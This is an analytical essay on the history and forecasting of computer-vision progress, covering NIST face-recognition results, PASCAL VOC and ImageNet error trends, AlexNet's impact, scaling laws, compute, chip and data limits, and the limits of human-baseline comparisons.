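Progress on this task was slow for the next few years. NIST found that the four groups that entered in both 2010 and 2013 had improved by 10% to almost 30%. One of them reduced its error rate from 8.9% to 6.4%, which implies a halving time of more than six years. Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves by a Factor of 20 Since 2014* gives the share of failed searches as 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The halving time therefore fell from about twelve years between 2010 and 2014 to less than one year between 2014 and 2018.

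A forecaster who extended the 2010–2014 trend would have expected about 3% of searches to fail in 2018, but the actual failure rate was about sixteen times lower. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) called the earlier period "evolution" and the later one a "revolution". The developers attributed the revolution to neural networks. At least 30 developers had programs that beat the best one from late 2013, so the improvement was not due to one outstanding company.

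The size of the total improvement depends on which searches are compared. Machine Design's figures give a factor of 25 between 2010 and 2018, while NIST puts it at about 100. Errors on the easier photographs had little room left to fall. In the most favourable setting, the best program NIST tested missed 58 of 154,549 searches. Some of the remaining "misses" were faults in the test, such as pictures with no face in them or records with the wrong name. After NIST removed the faulty pictures it had found, one program's miss rate in a database of 12 million people fell from 0.25% to 0.08%, which means that about two-thirds of its apparent misses had been faults in the test.

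NIST still objected to calling frontal face recognition solved. Many programs were much worse than the leaders, and only the best worked well on poor-quality pictures or on people who had aged a lot since their first photograph.

### Faces in 2026

Neurotechnology, a company that enters NIST's tests, summarised the results as of 19 October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026). It reported that the best program on mugshot pairs missed 0.20% of them, and the best program on visa photographs paired with border photographs missed 0.14%.

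The drop from 0.3% in 2010 to 0.14% in 2026 doesn't by itself show how fast the field improved, because the 2026 test is harder. It allows only one false match in a million, compared with one in a thousand in 2010, and it uses webcam pictures that border staff take, often in a hurry and against bright backgrounds. Comparing the two figures would require running an old program on the new test or a new program on the old one.

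Error rates can also make progress look too fast. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes error rates on mugshot-type and visa photographs falling from close to 50% to a fraction of a percent in the four years to 2020, which would mean they halved about every seven months. But NIST had already measured an error rate of 0.3% on visa photographs in 2010, so the 50% figure must reflect different pictures, a stricter threshold or weaker algorithms.

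The 2026 results show more room for improvement on pictures from unattended kiosks, where people often look down or stand partly out of frame, than on mugshots. On mugshots, the median developer's program missed 0.44%, close to the best one's 0.20%. On kiosk pictures, the best missed 3.34% and the median 13.17%.

Database searches are still improving, at least at one company. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported an error rate more than 40% below that of its 2025 entry on a search of visa and border photographs. This implies that errors halve every one to two years or so, depending on when in 2025 the company submitted that entry. The company chose to publicize a favorable result, so the result shows that large gains were still possible in 2026 but not how common they were.

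### The PASCAL VOC plateau

PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, tested a broader skill than face recognition. Programs had to find twenty kinds of everyday object, including bicycles, birds, bottles and sofas, then draw a box around each object and name it.

A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. For example, a box of 20 by 20 pixels that completely contained an object of 10 by 10 pixels would score only 100/400, or 0.25, and fail. Programs attached a confidence to every box. The scorers went through each program's boxes from most to least confident, tracking how many objects it had found and how many false alarms it had raised. The final score, mean average precision, summarises these results for each kind of object and then averages over the twenty kinds. A perfect program would score 100%.

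Scores had levelled off by the early 2010s. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote that progress was generally agreed to have been slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining several systems or making minor changes to methods that already worked. On the 2010 version of the test, a well-tuned standard method scored 33.4% and the best system 40.4%.

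Object recognition did stall for about three years, although researchers presenting a new method have a reason to describe the old ones as stuck. The leading score was far below the maximum and many capable groups were competing, so neither saturation nor lack of interest explains the flat scores. Progress on other tests was also slow at the time. Face searches improved little between 2010 and 2013, and the best ImageNet entry without a neural network was slightly worse in 2012 than in 2011.

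It ended when Girshick and colleagues, a Berkeley group that included Malik, found a way to use the type of neural network that had just won the ImageNet contest. Their system, R-CNN, worked as follows:

1. An existing program proposed about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region to 227 by 227 pixels, the size the network needed.
3. The network turned each region into a list of 4,096 numbers.
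4. A simple classifier for each kind of object scored that list, and the system discarded boxes that overlapped a better-scoring one.

The PASCAL contest provided only 5,717 fully annotated training pictures, far too few to train a network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers. The Berkeley group first trained the network to name the objects in ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, which have no boxes marking where the objects are, and then trained it further on the PASCAL pictures. The second stage raised its score by 8 percentage points.

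R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 test and 53.3% on the 2012 one, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best. A University of Amsterdam system that used the same program to propose regions, but described them with hand-designed features, scored 35.1% on the 2010 test. R-CNN scored 50.2% on that test even before a final step that adjusted the boxes, so most of the gain came from how the network described the regions.

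How well a neural network detected objects depended on how it was used. R-CNN scored 58.5% on the 2007 version of the test, while a network that another group trained to predict the boxes directly scored 30.5%. At the ImageNet workshop in 2012, researchers had argued vigorously about whether the new networks would help with detection at all. R-CNN showed that they could, but its design was rather clumsy and needed 13 seconds on a graphics processor just to propose and describe the regions in one picture.

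The improvement was also uneven, and a jump in the average can hide tasks that hardly improved. R-CNN scored 53.0% on birds, up from a previous best of 25.9%, but its 35.9% on bottles was barely above the 35.5% scored by the standard older method.

### ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

The contest that had supplied the network ran for another four years. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, charted the winning error and the number of entries in each year. Combined with the more exact figures from Russakovsky and colleagues and the official 2017 results from ImageNet, the record for naming objects is:

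| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from the year before | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 47% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 17% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 115 |

Over the seven years, the error halved about every 1.9 years on average (7 × ln 2 / ln(28.2/2.25)). The figure for 2010–2014 happens to be the same, which makes progress look steadier than it was. The halving time was nearly eight years between the first two contests, 1.4 years from 2011 to 2015, and three years from 2015 to 2017.

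These are results under the contest's standard rules. In 2012 the Toronto team also submitted a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Its error was 15.3%, and some accounts quote that number.

By 2017 the contest had little room left for progress. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, says the organisers retired the classification task with its job "essentially done". The results could still separate the top entries, though. The runner-up's error was 2.48%, and the winner made about 230 fewer mistakes on 100,000 test pictures, a gap too large to put down to luck. The winner's error would also have had to halve almost three more times to reach the rate of wrong labels that Russakovsky and colleagues had found, about 0.3%. Researchers kept using the pictures after the contest ended, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020)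 notes that scores kept rising until 2020, but more slowly than before. The contest's winners had already passed the usual human baseline, although that is a weaker achievement than it sounds.

### How big a jump was AlexNet?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how abruptly AlexNet, the Toronto network that won in 2012, improved on earlier results. It calculates how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the one year that had actually passed.

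The winning entry's plain error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier pace, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so progress jumped about three years ahead of that trend.

Percentage points understate gains at low error rates, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with two other measures. The first was the logarithm of the error rate, which counts every halving equally. The second was the reciprocal of the error rate, or the number of pictures per mistake, which gives even more weight to gains at low error rates.

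| Scale | Change 2010–2011 | Change 2011–2012 | Years' worth of progress | Jump beyond the one year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | About 3 years |
| Logarithm of error, in halvings | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | About 4 years |
| Reciprocal, in pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | About 6 years |

The best scale for extrapolation is one on which past progress forms a straight line, so a long record could help to choose between the three scales. This record has only two contests, and a straight line fits any two points on any scale, so it can't be used to choose. But AI Impacts, which counts a jump of at least ten years' progress as a large discontinuity, concluded that AlexNet fell short of that on all three scales.

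Even that conclusion depends on the 2.4-point figure, which there is reason to doubt. Only four teams competed in 2011, down from eleven in 2010, and the 2010 winner did not return. The 2011 winner, Xerox's research centre in Europe, had come second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%, so it improved by 7.8 points in a year. If that was the normal rate of progress, AlexNet was a jump of between about two months and a year and a half, depending on the scale.

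The jump looks much larger when AlexNet is compared with the other 2012 entries. The best entry without a neural network had an error rate of 26.2%, which means the older methods had improved by only one percentage point a year since 2010. At that pace, AlexNet was about ten years ahead of its rivals measured by error rate, and about seventeen years ahead measured by the reciprocal of the error rate. Each of these baselines is defensible, and the jump ranges from negligible to enormous depending on which one is used.

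There is better evidence that something changed in the years after AlexNet. AlexNet cut the error rate by 36%, a smaller proportional gain than the winners made in 2014 and 2015, so most of the fall in error came later. Detection scores jumped in 2013, and face searches improved twentyfold between 2014 and 2018. These tests used different pictures, rules and entrants, so it would be a strange coincidence if progress on all of them had sped up within a few years for unrelated reasons. The case for a trend break rests much more on this agreement than on any single result.

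### Detection and video

ImageNet's organisers also ran a detection contest from 2013, similar to PASCAL VOC but with 200 kinds of object instead of twenty. The best score rose from 23% in 2013 to 44% in 2014, 62% in 2015, 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. The 2014 gain came partly from a rule change that let teams train their systems on outside data, and the best system without it scored 37%. Even so, the best score more than tripled in four years, after three nearly flat years on PASCAL VOC.

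One can compute a halving time from scores like these by using the shortfall, the distance from 100%. It fell from 77 points to 27, giving a halving time of about 2.6 years. Here too, the size of an improvement depends on whether it is measured by score or by shortfall. On the 2010 PASCAL test, R-CNN raised the best score by a third but reduced the shortfall by only 22%, from 59.6 points to 46.3.

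In a related task, a program had to name the main object in a picture and draw a box around it. The winning program's error rate fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 6.2% in 2017, halving about every 2.2 years. AlexNet reduced it by a fifth in 2012, but the largest drop came in 2015, from 25% to 9%. Someone who followed only this task would therefore have dated the breakthrough to 2015 instead of 2012.

Object detection in video shows how a plateau can be misleading. The best score in a contest for finding objects in video clips rose from 68% in 2015, its first year, to 81% in 2016, but only to 82% in 2017. That year, the best score on a stricter version, in which programs also had to follow each object from frame to frame, rose from 54.5% to 64.1%. The stricter version still left plenty of room for improvement, and the easier one had not reached its maximum either, so its flat year may just have been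 a year of slow progress.

### Halving times compared

Several of these rates come from only two or three measurements. Detection scores appear as shortfalls, and halving times for shortfalls are not strictly comparable with those for errors. The 2026 results have no halving time because NIST's earlier one-to-one tests used easier conditions.

| Series | Dates | Start | End | Halving time | Saturated? |
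|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching, FERET photographs | 1993–1997 | 79% | 54% | 7.3 years | No |
| Face matching, visa photographs | 2002–2010 | 20% | 0.3% | 1.3 years | Nearly, by 2010 |
| Face search | 2010–2014 | 5% | 4% | 12 years | No |
| Face search | 2014–2018 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.9 years | Nearly, by 2018, on good frontal pictures |
| Face matching, mugshots | 2026 | – | 0.20% | – | Nearly |
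| Face matching, border against kiosk | 2026 | – | 3.34% | – | No |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 detection | Best before R-CNN to R-CNN (2013) | 59.6 points | 46.3 points | None (a single jump) | No |
| ImageNet, naming objects | 2010–2017 | 28.2% | 2.25% | 1.9 years | Nearly, by 2017 |
| ImageNet, naming and locating | 2011–2017 | 42.5% | 6.2% | 2.2 years | No |
| ImageNet detection | 2013–2017 | 77 points | 27 points | 2.6 years | No |
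| ImageNet video detection | 2015–2017 | 32 points | 18 points | 2.4 years | No, though nearly flat in 2017 |

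## What drove the gains, and could those causes run out?

Vision systems improved because developers trained them with more compute, more images and better methods. If researchers can work out how much each input contributed, they can ask how long people can keep adding to it. Money, chips and electricity are easier to measure than how close a field is to human-level performance.

### Why 2012 surprised the field

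AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture. Banks were already using LeCun's convolutional networks to read cheques by the mid-1990s. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, AlexNet differed from LeCun's networks mainly in size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

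Training a network that large takes many examples, which ImageNet supplied, and a lot of arithmetic, which graphics processors performed. Nvidia had designed these chips to draw video games by doing many small calculations at once, and training a neural network can be split up in the same way. The Toronto team used two of them and trained its network hundreds of times faster than it could have on an ordinary processor.

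Few people had expected much from either ingredient. In 2007 a mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, that she had taken the idea "way too far", and a 2009 conference accepted her paper as a poster instead of a talk. Downloads of the Nvidia software that let graphics chips do other work peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Neural networks had also disappointed researchers who tried them on larger and more complex images in the 1990s.

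The doubts about data were fairly reasonable, given the programs people had. Entries in the first two ImageNet contests improved so little that Li began to wonder whether her critics were right. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) later trained networks of many sizes on up to three billion images. One small network did equally well at every dataset size, while the largest still improved when the dataset grew from one billion images to three. When adding more of one input stops helping, the limit may be another input, so flat returns are a poor reason to predict a stall.

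### Separating compute, data and methods

One way to isolate the effect of better methods is to measure how much compute newer ones need to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% in their version. They trained later networks until each matched it, then calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it required 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass.

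That means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. But the figure of 44 depends on some minor choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also suspect that their method understates progress, because it measures only from AlexNet onward and leaves out the advance of reaching that level in the first place.

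Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted an equation to the published results of 124 ImageNet models. It predicts top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's single best guess is right:

accuracy ≈ σ(0.889 + 0.154 ln C + 0.159 t) × σ(1.783 + 0.063 ln D + 0.019 t)

Here C is training compute and D is the number of training images, both as multiples of AlexNet's, and t is the number of years since 2012. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For AlexNet, the equation gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the 63% AlexNet scored. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, a shortage of compute or data limits the result even when the other is plentiful.

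The terms in t stand for better methods. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to the first bracket, and a year of better methods adds 0.159, so roughly eight months of better methods has the same effect as doubling the compute. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many resampled versions of their data, the average was 8.95 months. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance falls 2.5-fold each year, or by about 0.4 orders of magnitude.

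The 95% interval is wide, running from 3.6 to 25.4 months, which means a yearly reduction anywhere between tenfold and 1.4-fold. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months falls well inside it, so the two studies don't really conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the difference to Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target, since harder targets give shorter halving times. But their appendix gives 7.7 months for a target of 60%, which is near AlexNet's level, so the choice of target probably explains little of the difference.

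They also estimated how much date, compute and data each contributed to the gains between pairs of well-known models. They changed these from the older model's values to the newer one's, one at a time, and used the equation to predict the gain at each step. Each factor's contribution depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged over all possible orders, a technique from game theory known as the Shapley value.

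| From | To | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNeXt-101 (2016) | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2016) | ViT-e (2022) | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Methods mattered most in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later. A shortage of chips or images would therefore slow progress more now than in 2014. But this split depends on the equation's assumption that methods improve at a constant rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to test that assumption.

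### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Papers such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still use the nine-month figure for vision, but most newer measurements come from language models, and they disagree widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models and gets estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, using a method it describes as quite unreliable. With estimates this far apart, it is hard to tell whether methods are improving faster or slower than they did in 2022.

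*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from a small model, one by one and together, and could account for less than a tenfold reduction. They then trained models of several sizes and found that the largest innovation saves more compute as models grow. That innovation was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies most current language models. It cut compute about 8-fold at a modest level of performance, 29-fold at a higher one, and an estimated 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models.

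They estimate that that switch and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of what earlier studies recorded as steadily improving methods may have been the benefit of running a few good methods on more and more compute. If that also holds for vision, slower growth in compute would slow the measured progress in methods too, and a forecaster couldn't treat the two as independent.

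Their largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the estimates for large models are extrapolations. There is some sign of the same effect in vision. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer no more compute than LeCun's 1989 network used. The miniature transformer performed poorly, although large ones are excellent.

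### What one halving of error costs

Over a wide range, the error rate E of a well-designed model falls as a power of its training compute C:

E = kC^(−α)

The constant k depends on the task, and the exponent α measures how quickly error falls as compute grows. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line sloping down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such a law is a local summary of experiments and not a theorem. Similar laws can still predict well a short way beyond the data they were fitted to. In *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), curves fitted to models with up to 130 million adjustable numbers predicted the error of a model with 458 million to within 2% on one set of tasks and 8% on another.

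To halve the error, compute C must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α). *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) measured α for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. It tested the models on ImageNet without training them on ImageNet's labels. For OpenAI's original CLIP models, α was 0.16, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.16) = 2^6.25, or about 76 times as much compute. For the paper's own models, which used the same designs but public data, α was 0.11, so halving the error takes about 545 times as much.

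The time this takes depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 76-fold increase takes ln 76 / ln 5 = 2.7 years. At 2.5-fold a year, it takes ln 76 / ln 2.5 = 4.7 years.

| Models | Exponent | Compute for one halving | Time at 5× a year | Time at 2.5× a year |
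|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 0.16 | 76× | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| Cherti and colleagues' models | 0.11 | 545× | 3.9 years | 6.9 years |

Halving the growth rate from 5-fold to 2.5-fold makes progress about 1.8 times slower. Better methods shorten all of these times. If they also cut the compute needed by 2.5-fold each year, independently of the growth in compute, the times in the first row fall to 1.7 and 2.4 years. These are close to the 1.9-year halving time of the ImageNet contest, although the contest allowed five guesses per picture and CLIP got only one.

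The exponent of 0.16 comes from just three OpenAI models. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the difference between the two rows. If they are right, choosing training images well can save as much compute as several years of new chips provide.

### Does error have a floor?

Zhai and colleagues found that their largest models began to fall behind the straight line. They got a better fit by adding a constant, E = aC^(−b) + c, where c is an error that no amount of compute would remove. (They also added a small correction for the weakest models.)

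*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to smaller models, with and without the constant that sets a floor on error, and used them to predict how larger models would perform. The largest CLIP model got 78.4% of ImageNet pictures right. The curve with the floor had predicted 77.3% and the one without it 80.6%, so some flattening seems real.

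The floor can affect the compute needed far more than the exponent does. Nezhurina and colleagues' fit for CLIP has an exponent of 0.227 and a floor of 11.1%. To go from 24% error to 12%, a CLIP model would have to cut the part above the floor from 12.9 points to 0.9. That takes about 120,000 times as much compute, or more than seven years of 5-fold annual growth. They also trained MaMMUT, a model that learns to write captions as well as match them to images. Its fitted floor is 7.6%, and the same improvement would take only about 280 times as much compute, or three and a half years at the same growth rate.

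Each floor applies to a particular way of training, so it is decent evidence that one method is nearing its limit but weak evidence about where machine vision as a whole will stop. By 2021, Zhai and colleagues had a model with an error of 9.55% on ImageNet, below the floor estimated for CLIP, after further training on ImageNet's own labels. The floors are also hard to estimate. When Nezhurina and colleagues took their measurements with a training schedule that needed less compute, they estimated MaMMUT's floor at 19.8%, but the large MaMMUT model they released had an error of 19.7%.

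### Money, chips and electricity

The best argument for a slowdown is that spending can't keep growing as it has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the AI company Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It has been growing about 4-fold a year, and three more years at that pace would bring it to around $2.6 trillion a year, which no company could plausibly pay. In June 2026 Epoch AI also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

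*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If that continued but budgets stopped growing, a 76-fold increase would take 10.7 years, or 3.3 years if better methods also kept cutting the compute needed 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that methods would then improve more slowly too, so the actual time would probably be between those two figures. Progress would be slower than in the 2010s, but error rates would still fall by half or more over a decade.

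Vision also has room to grow within existing training budgets. The large CLIP models that Nezhurina and colleagues discuss took less than 10²² operations to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, at least 50,000 times as much. If error has no floor, that increase would halve it about two and a half times at OpenAI's exponent. Someone would have to think a better vision model was worth the money, and would need enough pictures to train it on.

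Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It found some evidence of a further slowdown, but this was not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Broadcom, however, shipped twice as much computing power in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

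The fall from 6-fold to 2.5-fold is a slowdown in growth, not a fall in supply. At 2.5-fold annual growth, factories that sell 100 units of computing power this quarter will sell 250 in the same quarter next year and 625 the year after. Even if sales stayed at 100 units a quarter, the total installed would keep rising until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. A chip shortage would stop progress only if it held training compute flat while methods and data also stopped improving.

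But 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales does limit how long the largest training runs can keep growing 5-fold a year. At those rates, each year's largest run needs twice as large a share of new chips as the last. If the largest run started at 1% of the supply, it would need all of it in under seven years. The slower column of the table above is therefore a better guide to the long term than the faster one.

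Electricity could also limit growth. Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state. If the figure is 30 gigawatts and grows in step with chip sales, AI would need about 470 gigawatts in three years, roughly the average consumption of the United States. Either chips will have to do much more work per watt or growth will have to slow. By mid-2026, however, power had not stopped companies from building larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

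### Are there enough pictures?

Larger models need more examples as well as more compute. Nezhurina and colleagues' estimates imply that a CLIP model with 76 times the compute should train on about 23 times as many examples, or some 500 billion in all. The same picture can serve as an example more than once, but the benefit shrinks after a few repeats. They trained their large MaMMUT model on 12.8 billion examples drawn from 1.4 billion pictures, using each picture about nine times. It reached 80.3% accuracy, below the 82% their curve predicted for training without repeats. If each picture were used three times, 500 billion examples would require about 170 billion different pictures.

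The largest reported collection is smaller than that. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, assembled 100 billion image–text pairs from the web, ten times more than any earlier dataset they knew of. So the web held at least ten times as many pictures as developers had been using, but perhaps only enough for about one more halving by this route. Public collections can also shrink. When Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded one list of two billion web images, about 30% of the links were dead. Video could supply many more frames, but neighbouring frames are so alike that a model learns much less from a billion of them than from a billion separate photographs. The shortage is worse for robots, because the web has no comparable store of recorded robot movements.

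More pictures may not help much. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 10 billion and on 100 billion image-text pairs, using equal compute, and the larger dataset only reduced its ImageNet error from 25.6% to 24.9%. They found no significant gain across the standard benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence for diminishing returns, and someone who looked only at those benchmarks could reasonably conclude that adding data no longer helped.

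The larger dataset did help with things that are rare on the web. In one test, a model has to identify where in the world a photograph of a household object comes from, after seeing ten examples per place. The larger dataset raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Standard benchmarks such as ImageNet barely measure this kind of improvement, because they mostly contain things that are common in Western photographs, and 10 billion pictures already include enough examples of those.

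The gains from larger models are just as uneven. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, gave 26 models multiple-choice questions about detailed images, at resolutions from 224 pixels to 8K. The models' language components ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion adjustable numbers. In about 31% of pairings of a model family with a question, the family answered correctly less than a fifth of the time across all sizes and resolutions, and did hardly better at the largest settings. The estimated error that would remain at any scale was mostly near zero for reading text and identifying objects, but 78% for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite pictures. The study varied size and resolution within existing model families, so it leaves open whether new training methods or better-chosen pictures would help models answer those questions correctly.

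## Do high benchmark scores mean that machines can see as people do?

High benchmark scores alone do not mean that machines can see as people do. The claim that computers had overtaken people on ImageNet dates from 2015 and rested on a comparison with one person, who had labelled 1,500 photographs.

### One annotator's score

That person was Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, whose 5.1% error was the better of the two human scores that Russakovsky and colleagues reported. On the same 1,500 pictures, GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 6.8% wrong, about 25 pictures more than Karpathy. Early in 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94%, in a paper with the words "surpassing human-level performance" in its title. This was effectively a tie, because a score from 1,500 pictures has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The 3.6% error that won the contest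 later that year was clearly lower than Karpathy's.

The date when machines overtook people on this task depends on which people are tested. AI Impacts tested five people, drawn from its own staff and their friends, with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% of the pictures right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet had already beaten that median in 2012.

In a 2015 online argument that also produced some ten-year predictions, a mathematician working in industry examined the mistakes made by Karpathy and by the machines. About two-thirds of Karpathy's errors came from not knowing a dog breed or a similarly fine distinction, not remembering what was on the list of labels, or having seen too few examples of a category. The machines failed on small or thin objects, strange colours, unexpected angles, crowded scenes, half-hidden objects, and paintings or shadows of things. The mathematician concluded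 that most of the machine errors were failures of sight, but almost none of the human errors were. Such difficult pictures are rare in ImageNet and barely affect the score, but cases like them could matter a great deal in a kitchen or on a street.

An opponent in the argument thought machine vision was nearly solved. The mathematician conceded that the machines' strengths might come to outweigh their weaknesses, as in chess, where computers beat everyone but still do some things worse than people. Another participant distrusted human baselines altogether, because "better than human" usually means only that a program matches the official labels more often than another person does. Where the labels are debatable, a program can score higher than a person by learning the labellers' habits.

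### New photographs, odd angles and wrong labels

If the mathematician was right, programs with excellent ImageNet scores should do much worse on pictures taken differently. Several groups checked this over the next few years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by the original method and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the better models stayed ahead and their lead grew, which would be unexpected if they had merely adapted to the old test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall to a statistical bias in how the new pictures were matched to the old ones. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. ImageNet scores were therefore a fairly reliable guide to performance on pictures like those in ImageNet.

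Scores fell much further on ObjectNet. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built it by paying people to photograph household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles, in unusual positions and in rooms where the objects don't belong. Models that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs.

Two years later, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, recovered most of that loss. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both got 76.2% of ImageNet right with a single guess. On ObjectNet, CLIP got 72.3% and ResNet-101 got 32.6%. On the test set that Recht and colleagues had built, CLIP got 70.1% and ResNet-101 got 64.3%. Two models with the same ImageNet score therefore differed by almost 40 points at recognising things like a chair lying on its side, an ability that ImageNet did not measure.

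The labels had problems too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels, asked online workers to check them, and estimated that about 6% of ImageNet's validation pictures had label errors. This is twenty times the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues had found, partly because the newer count includes pictures that deserve two labels. The contest allows five guesses per picture, so many of these errors don't lower a model's score. But a model that scores well above 94% with a single guess is probably reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes.

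### The president's toe on the scale

In October 2012, two years before taking the ImageNet test, Karpathy (2012) used a photograph in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* to argue that the field was "really, really far away" from its goal. At the ImageNet workshop that same month, researchers discussed AlexNet's victory. According to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, the photograph shows Marvin Nicholson, Barack Obama's trip director, weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas while Obama puts a toe on the scale.

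Karpathy listed what a viewer has to grasp to find this funny. Some of the people in the hallway are only reflections in mirrors. One of the people is Obama. A foot pressing on a scale makes the reading go up, and the man on the scale doesn't know about the foot, but the people watching do. A list of object names ("person, mirror, scale") contains almost none of this.

The photograph is now too famous to be a good test. It has been on the web for years together with Karpathy's explanation of the joke, so a model trained on web text could explain it without working anything out from the pixels. A better test would use the same kind of question about pictures that nobody has written about.

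### Humanity's Sixth Sense

In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that labels data and tests models, and the AI company Elorian published *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of 522 questions about 288 pictures and 234 silent video clips. The questions ask, for example, whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody stops running after a bus. Reviewers threw out any question that a sharp close-up would answer, because the test is meant to measure what people infer from a scene rather than how much fine detail they can see. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on a short checklist.

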